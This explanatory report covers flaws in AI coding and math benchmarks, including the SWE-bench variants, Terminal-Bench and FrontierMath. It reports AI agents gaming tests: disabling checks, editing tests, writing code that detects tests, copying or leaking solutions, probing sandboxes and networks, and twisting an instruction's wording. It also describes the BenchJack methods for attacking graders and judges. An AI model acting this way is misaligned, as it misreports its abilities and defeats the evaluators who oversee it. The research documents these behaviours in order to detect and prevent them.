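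On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that clearly would not work as a fix. In one, the model was supposed to fix a bug that triggered an internal check, but it disabled the check instead. All five models also tried to edit the tests on a few tasks, but this never worked because the grader restores the test files before running them.

That protection is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages:

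1. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores an agent, and where the grader handles anything that the agent can change.
2. It searches for eight types of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach, a grader that runs code from the agent, or an AI judge that follows instructions hidden in an answer.
3. It writes an attack and tests it through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test.

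The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which is a collection of quite different tasks, the attack worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a near-perfect score. The most common flaws behind the successful attacks were an environment shared by the agent and the grader, and a grader that trusted results the agent could alter. SWE-bench Verified restores the official test files, but not all the other files that can affect the reported test results.

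These results show that the tests can be hacked, but not that any particular score was obtained that way. BenchJack was told to get the highest score without doing the work, while an agent in a normal run is asked to fix a bug. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could pass almost all of the tasks by tampering, but when CAISI reviewed five models' runs, it found no successful tampering with the tests and five passes that used code fitted to the tests.

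The models CAISI tested are now old, and newer ones attack graders in more elaborate ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. Rogero also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

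### Tests that no honest answer can pass

In ordinary runs, someone has to judge whether the agent passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that judgment by altering the tests to contradict the task. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent not to modify the tests and to follow the description if the tests conflict with it, so any pass means the agent broke the instructions.

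The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. They discarded any altered SWE-bench task that either the original fix or an empty patch could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts with feedback.

Changing one expected value in a SWE-bench task's tests to a wrong one makes the task impossible to pass with a correct solution. Five leading models of 2025 still passed between 39% and 76% of the tasks changed this way. GPT-5 had the highest rate, but it passed only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change. To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that recognized a particular test or returned different outputs for the same input.

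These rates do not apply to the real SWE-bench, where agents cannot see the hidden tests. They measure what a model tends to do when visible tests conflict with its instructions. Some passes may also reflect confusion about whether to trust the tests or the instructions, since a programmer might reasonably assume that a test in the project is right and the description is out of date. But confusion is a less plausible explanation for code written to return different answers to the same input.

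Different tests of this kind can also rank models differently. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, which offers other ways to game programming tests. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

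### When the submitter rigs the run

A leaderboard that accepts scores from outside also has to trust the submitter's software. Terminal-Bench has published several cases in which this went wrong:

- OpenBlock changed the time limits in its first submission of an agent called OB-1. It told the organizers that it had not known this was against the rules, and resubmitted. OpenBlock also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program, for which the organizers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard and OpenBlock publicly apologized.
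- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, received each task's tests along with its other files. QuantFlow called this an accident of how it had adapted its software. The organizers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organizers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

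Terminal-Bench lists ForgeCode under cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking, and which label fits is not obvious. Stein, Brown and colleagues call the case developer cheating in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. They found it with Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and has an AI agent search the groups for suspicious patterns, including ones that no single transcript would reveal.

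They ran Meerkat on 364 transcripts from ForgeCode's entry, which was then first on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 81.8%. On two tasks, the notes clearly contained the exact answer. For one of these tasks, the notes also included an earlier run's score of zero, the wrong answer it had written, and the expected answer. This looks more like information from a previous graded attempt than something the agent found online, so Terminal-Bench's explanation may not cover every case.

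For every run that mentioned the notes, Stein and colleagues then substituted the result of the next-best entry using the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score by ten points to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place. The drop probably overstates the effect of the leaked answers, because notes can also contain legitimate advice and the researchers saw only the parts that appeared in the transcripts. Even so, it is a large difference, and the final score alone would not have revealed it.

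Only people with the transcripts could have found this. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every passing run, and plans to have an AI judge check them all and to let submitters challenge its findings.

### Searches in a sealed environment

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do when there is no answer to find. Gui took 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, all large open-source projects. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all later history from the projects. Agents could read files but not change them, and had to propose a solution. Eight models made three attempts at each task, and Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline.

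Gui counted searches for later versions in the project's history, for deleted material in its internal storage, and for newer copies of the code or tests elsewhere on the machine. Gui also counted attempts to reach outside the sealed environment, but did not count reading the history with routine commands or writing a fix from memory.

On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made such a search. In one Linux task, a DeepSeek model tried to find a second copy of the code. It guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark's copy of the project might still contain the fix. It then looked for deleted history and tested the network connection. When all of this failed, it stopped searching and worked on the problem.

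The models differed widely in how often they searched. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, two MiniMax models searched on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code made only one search. Its task was to fix a fault in how FFmpeg is built, and Gui thinks inspecting the installed software was a normal part of that work. Claude Opus 4.8 also had one flagged search across all 20 tasks, on the same problem. Cursor found that the same model often looked up fixes, but Cursor's environment had answers to find and a working web connection, and used a different harness.

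Gui concludes that models learned to search for answers during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked them. Poolside's experience makes this plausible, but Gui could not test it without access to the models' training. Some of the flagged searches may be legitimate, since a programmer working on the Linux kernel might well look for its source files on the machine. The study included no GPT models.

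The searches could not raise scores in this environment because there was nothing to find, but they suggest that evaluators should expect an agent to try every available route.

### How well the remedies work

**Removing history and blocking the web.** To stop agents from looking up a fix, SWE-bench's maintainers now strip later changes from the project history. Cursor replaces the history with a single starting point and restores the original only for grading. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar repair, along with a block on GitHub, and warns that it may not be complete. The original history stays elsewhere on the same machine during the test, so a whole-disk search like those in Gui's study might find it.

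Blocking part of the web is harder. When Poolside cleaned the project history, its agent looked on GitHub. When the company blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives and package sites. The block also interfered with installing software that some tests needed. Some Terminal-Bench tasks cannot be done offline, such as one that requires the agent to download a video.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared the effects of blocking the network and telling agents not to take shortcuts. They removed later changes from the project history, then ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual three times per task. Three AI judges read each transcript and decided by majority vote whether the agent had tried to obtain the existing solution and whether that had helped. Using remembered code also counted. The table shows averages over the three models, calculated from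 the published results.

| Instruction against shortcuts | Network | Tasks passed | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with the help of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Open | 86.0% | 78.5% | 57.2% |
| No | Blocked | 74.4% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| Yes | Open | 75.2% | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Yes | Blocked | 75.7% | 12.1% | 4.3% |

Blocking the network barely changed how often agents tried to look up the fix, but it lowered the score by almost 12 points. The instruction alone lowered the score by about the same amount and also stopped most attempts. Using both did not lower the score further, so these models seem able to score about 75% without looking up the fix.

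The one in five runs that passed with a shortcut while offline probably relied mostly on memory. The instruction also forbade using remembered solutions, and the judges then saw far fewer cases, but the pass rate did not fall. Either the memories had not helped much, or the models kept using them without mentioning it in the transcript, since an instruction is less reliable at stopping a model from remembering than at stopping a visible search.

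The same study included DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks. Without the instruction, agents attempted shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs, but no more than 7.7% of runs passed with the help of a shortcut, even with an open network. Frequent attempts therefore do not necessarily inflate scores when no solution is available online.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. Nearly all of the original attacks then failed, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place, which small fixes cannot change.

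They then put the four more securely designed benchmarks (AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld) through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

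In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents cut the rate of passes on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their normal performance. This stopped Claude Opus 4.1's usual method, editing the tests, but did not prevent code written to recognize the tests.

Reviewers who read an agent's transcript can find hacks that the test designers did not foresee, provided the transcript shows signs of them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were highly effective in clear cases, and that checking the code with extra hidden tests added little. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Human reviewers in Ludwig's study agreed with the panel of judges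 on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successful shortcuts, so rates from such reviews can be off by several points in either direction.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how thoroughly someone looks. Stein and colleagues used Meerkat on Cybench and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times as much as earlier reviews had found. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends combining the verdicts of several AI reviewers and giving them the intended solution so they can recognize an unusual one. It also advises evaluators to publish transcripts where possible. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

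**Forbidding shortcuts in the prompt** is the easiest remedy, and its effect depends on the wording and the model. Roth and colleagues placed the solution and the hidden tests for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded every access automatically. The folder included a note explaining what the files were for. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model accessed them.

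| Instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 34.5 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 17.4 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Do not exploit leaked information | 2.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not open solution or test files | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

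For most models, a general warning roughly halved the rate of hacking, and a warning that named the problem nearly eliminated it. Gemini was the exception and hacked more with the general warning than without one. On one task, GLM-5.2 got around the strictest rule by running the files, reasoning that the instruction only forbade reading them.

An agent can access the solution without deceiving anyone. In one run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the file with the solution and offered to redo the task without it. An evaluator would still have to discard the result, but a user might be satisfied with that answer.

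The general warning is probably the most realistic case, because evaluators can only name loopholes they know about. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested more detailed rules on 22 models with 23 Cybench tasks. With no rules, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, far more than earlier reviews of Cybench had found. These agents had web search tools and were not told to avoid them, so many of the lookups broke no stated rule.

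Kouremetis then listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat, successfully or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the rules increased cheating in four models. The remaining attempts also shifted from searching the web to looking for the answer in the test's own files, which is harder to excuse as ordinary research.

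In ImpossibleBench, a strict instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on comparable SWE-bench tasks. Instructions seem to work less well on larger projects, at least for that model. They are still worth including because they state the rule explicitly, so an evaluator can mark a violation as a failure without arguing about what the task meant.

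## How often do coding tests mark answers wrongly?

Coding tests can reject a working fix or accept a faulty one, so a model can get the wrong mark even if it has never seen the task and uses no loopholes. According to audits, at least 16% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, as are around 30% in its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro.

### Working fixes that fail and faulty fixes that pass

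In the task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, a user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, but the hidden test file imports it, as OpenAI points out. If a solution has no function with exactly that name in the same place, the test file doesn't load and the solution fails, even if its diagrams are correct.

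Other tests check for things the task never asked for. The task `sympy__sympy-18199` concerns a function in the math library SymPy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where both sides must leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The human programmer fixed this bug and two other issues in one pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

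*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In the task `sympy-22714`, a bug makes the check reject ordinary points too when automatic evaluation is off. The human programmer corrected the check, while an agent called CodeStory disabled it whenever evaluation is off. The agent's patch removes the reported error and passes the tests, but it also lets SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

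### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. OpenAI reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Each task received ratings from three developers, who scored it from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If any of the three gave a 2 or 3, OpenAI dropped the task.

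The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict, since a single reviewer could remove a task. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as possible. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

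By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original fix, as in the pylint example. In 26, they checked behavior that the description did not mention, as in the first SymPy example. The other seven had various problems. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing these faults and signs of contamination it had found by questioning models. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

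### The ceiling on a score

The 59.4% figure is not the error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that o3 found difficult. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 82 / 500 = 16.4%. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated in 2025. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and passed everything else would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

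The top score at the time, 80.9%, was about 14 tasks below this ceiling. But the ceiling is approximate, because the 362 may include more flawed tasks, and it is sometimes possible to pass a flawed task.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) searched the whole benchmark for unfair tests. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, but not the gold patch, and decided whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, the judges together caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. These were clear cases, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline tasks.

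Both judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23.4%). The 30 best submissions to the leaderboard passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. So an unfair test makes a task much harder. Agents still pass some of these tasks by guessing what the test requires, working it out from the surrounding code or remembering the original fix.

Some tests require details that are hard to guess from the bug report. In one flagged task, Django crashes when a web form submits a date with an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the bug report. A developer might reasonably return the submitted values instead, as Django already does with other invalid dates. A model whose code returns "0-0-0" may well have seen the fix.

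Contamination therefore helps most on unfair tasks, and it may explain some of GPT-5.2's passes on 31 almost impossible tasks. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, the model's highest possible score rises to (418 + 31) / 500 = 89.8%. The 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI published evidence of memorization for only one of them, so lucky guesses may explain some of the others.

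Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how much credit patches lose because of unfair tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unfair requirements in the flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed. Because more patches always pass weaker tests, the researchers also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed.

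Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points, to the score of each of the top 30 submissions. The researchers call this an upper limit, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the evidence is not fully independent.

METR found far fewer unfair rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the sample is small, and the maintainers were strict even with human patches, so they could easily have rejected a working AI patch because of its style.

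### Passing patches that are wrong

Several groups have tried to measure how often tests accept bad patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, so Wang, Pradel and Liu also ran each project's other tests on patches from three agents. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between each agent's patch and the human programmer's patch. These tests found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches, but a patch can behave differently without being wrong. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong.

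*UTBoost* (2025) describes a tool that adds new tests to a benchmark. The tool and a correction to how SWE-bench reads test results together exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took a more aggressive approach, using GPT-5 to write tests for parts of the code that the existing tests had missed. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed, and added tests to catch them.

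The table shows how many passing patches failed each kind of check. The samples differ. The first figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who reran UTBoost's tests on newer submissions.

| Check on patches that had passed | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 1.0% |
| The project's other tests | 7.8% |
| The project's other tests and a comparison with the gold patch | about 11% |
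| Tests designed to catch deliberately wrong patches | 19.8% |
| Maintainers' decision on whether to merge | about half |

The 7.8% figure is probably the most reliable, because the project's own developers wrote those tests. The researchers extrapolated the 11% figure from the 77 patches they examined. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that wrong patches raised the three agents' scores by about six points.

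The 19.8% figure depends more on what counts as wrong. In one Django task, agents had to change how the program passes a password to a PostgreSQL database. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. Those 25 work with text passwords, the only kind the original test checks, but fail the new test, which uses a number. Yu and colleagues call these patches incorrect, but their summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test may itself check behavior the task didn't request.

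The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and, in 53 of them, corrected new tests that were too closely tied to the gold patch. With the corrected tests, the average score of the top 30 submissions fell by 14.6 points, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the average drop to 11.2 points.

METR's figure also covers style, but it reflects more than missing finishing touches. The gap between test scores and human judgment was about the same when METR counted every patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

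Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out in the average score. Among top submissions to SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests lowered scores by about 15 points, while loosened tests added a median of 45 tasks, or 9 points. But the errors affect some submissions more than others, so rankings change too. All 30 submissions changed rank under the stricter tests, and 28 of 30 did under the loosened ones. A lead of one or two points on this leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence that a submission is better.

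### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 software projects in several programming languages. The tasks usually need larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified tasks do. Each description lists requirements and the names that the tests rely on, to avoid problems like the one in the pylint task. Within eight months, the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

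The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit that used Claude to analyze 100 random tasks from the benchmark. The most common problem was lenient tests. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, people with an invitation should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks whether registration works without it.

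The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. In the program flipt, a programmer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" identical to "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the operator should return "true", but the test requires "false". The project later fixed the operator, but the benchmark kept the old test. A commenter who audited the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

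OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
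- Five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that missed part of the requested change. The two reviews differed most on the last fault, which the engineers chose as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals could be too low.

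OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and retracted its recommendation of the test five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the project history.

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which ones other companies use. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task for either audit, although it released the developers' ratings in 2024. Outsiders can check the few examples it describes but not the totals.

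Other audits support OpenAI's general conclusion. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35%, for unfair tests alone. But the researchers had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flagged fair tasks on this benchmark.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, which had an AI judge reassess solutions to 30 random Pro tasks. Pro's tests had rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve created DeepSWE, so these figures need independent confirmation.

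Newly written tasks can have unclear descriptions too. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions as underspecified, meaning that they don't mention something that the reference solution does but most models with passing solutions skip. The official tests may still grade these tasks fairly. In the two examples that the paper examines closely, every solution it audited passes the official tests.

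### How scores on SWE-bench Pro can exceed 70%

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores above 70% must have passed some broken tasks, which may seem impossible to do honestly. The top score of 80.3% is about 587 of 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 587 − 482 = 105 broken tasks.

Some broken tasks are easier than they should be. The engineers' 9.4% corresponds to about 69 tasks whose main fault is that the tests miss part of the change, so incomplete solutions can pass along with good ones. Adding these to the 482 sound tasks gives 551, or 75.4% of the benchmark. The remaining 36 or more passes must come from tasks with unfair tests or poor descriptions.

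As on SWE-bench Verified, a model can pass some of these tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests require. It may also be able to look up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a leading model that copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. A copied fix will normally pass even an unfair test, because the programmers wrote the test for that fix.

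### Repairing the benchmarks

Scale AI and Reflection AI tried to fix the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro V2. AI agents looked for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task description, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch had to solve the new version and pass the hidden tests. The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642.

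| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

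The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share OpenAI estimates is broken. But many of the repairs to grading software only limited which tests run, which may not affect any model's result. The first four rows alone total 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these are the same tasks OpenAI considers broken, because it hasn't published its list.

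One repaired task concerns vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner cannot read an application's name, it has to use the folder name instead. The hidden test expects "Sample", but agents returned "Sample.app" because the original description did not tell them to remove ".app". No model configuration had passed this task in the team's runs, but all five systems passed after engineers added the missing instruction.

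On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passed all but four tasks, or 99.4%. Every task was passed by at least one tested system, so none is impossible. These results suggest that most of the leading models' remaining failures on the old version came from faults in the benchmark. The researchers blocked web access during the test, but they acknowledge that models could still remember the fixes from training, so the new score doesn't measure how well the models would do on unfamiliar code.

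Terminal-Bench had a similar share of faulty tasks. In May 2026, its team released version 2.1, which fixes 28 (31%) of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had contradictory instructions. One required a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. Eight tasks allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

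Nine other tasks broke after the benchmark's release because they relied on outside software or web content that later changed. Expert review before release cannot catch this kind of fault, so a benchmark that depends on the internet needs regular checks even if its own files never change. Most of the systems the team retested scored higher on version 2.1. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and it came from changes to the benchmark rather than to the model.

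## Does keeping the questions secret make a test reliable?

An outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it because anyone can download its tasks. Keeping a test secret is meant to keep its answers out of training data, but it also prevents most of that outside checking. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, is probably the best-known secret test. Its secrecy seems to have worked fairly well against memorized answers, but 42% of the problems contained errors, which took about a year and a half to discover.

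### What each protection prevents

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specially for the benchmark, so a model can't have learned the answers from an old exam paper or a website. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first version, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). The forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts the pay for contributing problems at around $300 to $1,000.

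Epoch AI restricts access to the new problems and has published only a few as samples, because problems stay new only if few people see them. This matters most for later models, whose training data might otherwise include discussions of the problems.

A holdout set is the part of a benchmark that its builders withhold from parties who can see the rest. It guards against someone with legitimate access training on the problems, by mistake or on purpose. If a model does much better on the visible problems than on equally hard held-out ones, it has probably seen the answers.

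Epoch AI also runs its own tests of models on the benchmark. When an independent evaluator runs the tests, a developer can't choose the harness that gives its model the highest score or report only the model's best attempt.

The last protection is against lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and the chance of guessing one is meant to be below 1%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

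None of these measures prevents a wrong answer key, and secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice one.

### How a program checks research math

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 roughly matches hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. Most Tier 4 problems come from professors and postdocs, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem whose answer a program can check.

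According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens. It then submits a Python function that takes no input and returns the answer within 30 seconds. For the AIME problem about number bases, the function would only need the line `return 70`. A FrontierMath answer can also be an exact formula, written with SymPy.

As on the AIME, only the final answer counts, so making answers hard to guess does not stop models from reaching them through unjustified assumptions or numerical shortcuts. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, models had solved three of its 50 problems between them, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote one of the problems, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

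A secret problem can also have a partly public solution. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The problem therefore tested searching as much as mathematics, though it is hard to call this cheating, since Epoch AI allows models to look up papers and a mathematician would have been pleased to find this one.

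### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions.

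The public learned this in stages. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. It disclosed the partnership around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models, and explained OpenAI's ownership and access only later. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. The contract would have let Epoch AI tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI admits it should have been more open with them.

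OpenAI agreed not to train on the problems, but Digital Applied describes the agreement as verbal, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on the problems, a company that has the questions and answers can raise its score by using them to choose between model versions or training methods.

Epoch AI's test of o3 added to the suspicion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the best model in that round scored between 15% and 19%, and o3 came third. These scores are well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced for o3, but the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

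The holdout set provides better evidence. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems. The table shows GPT-5.4 Pro's results.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI does not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
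| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

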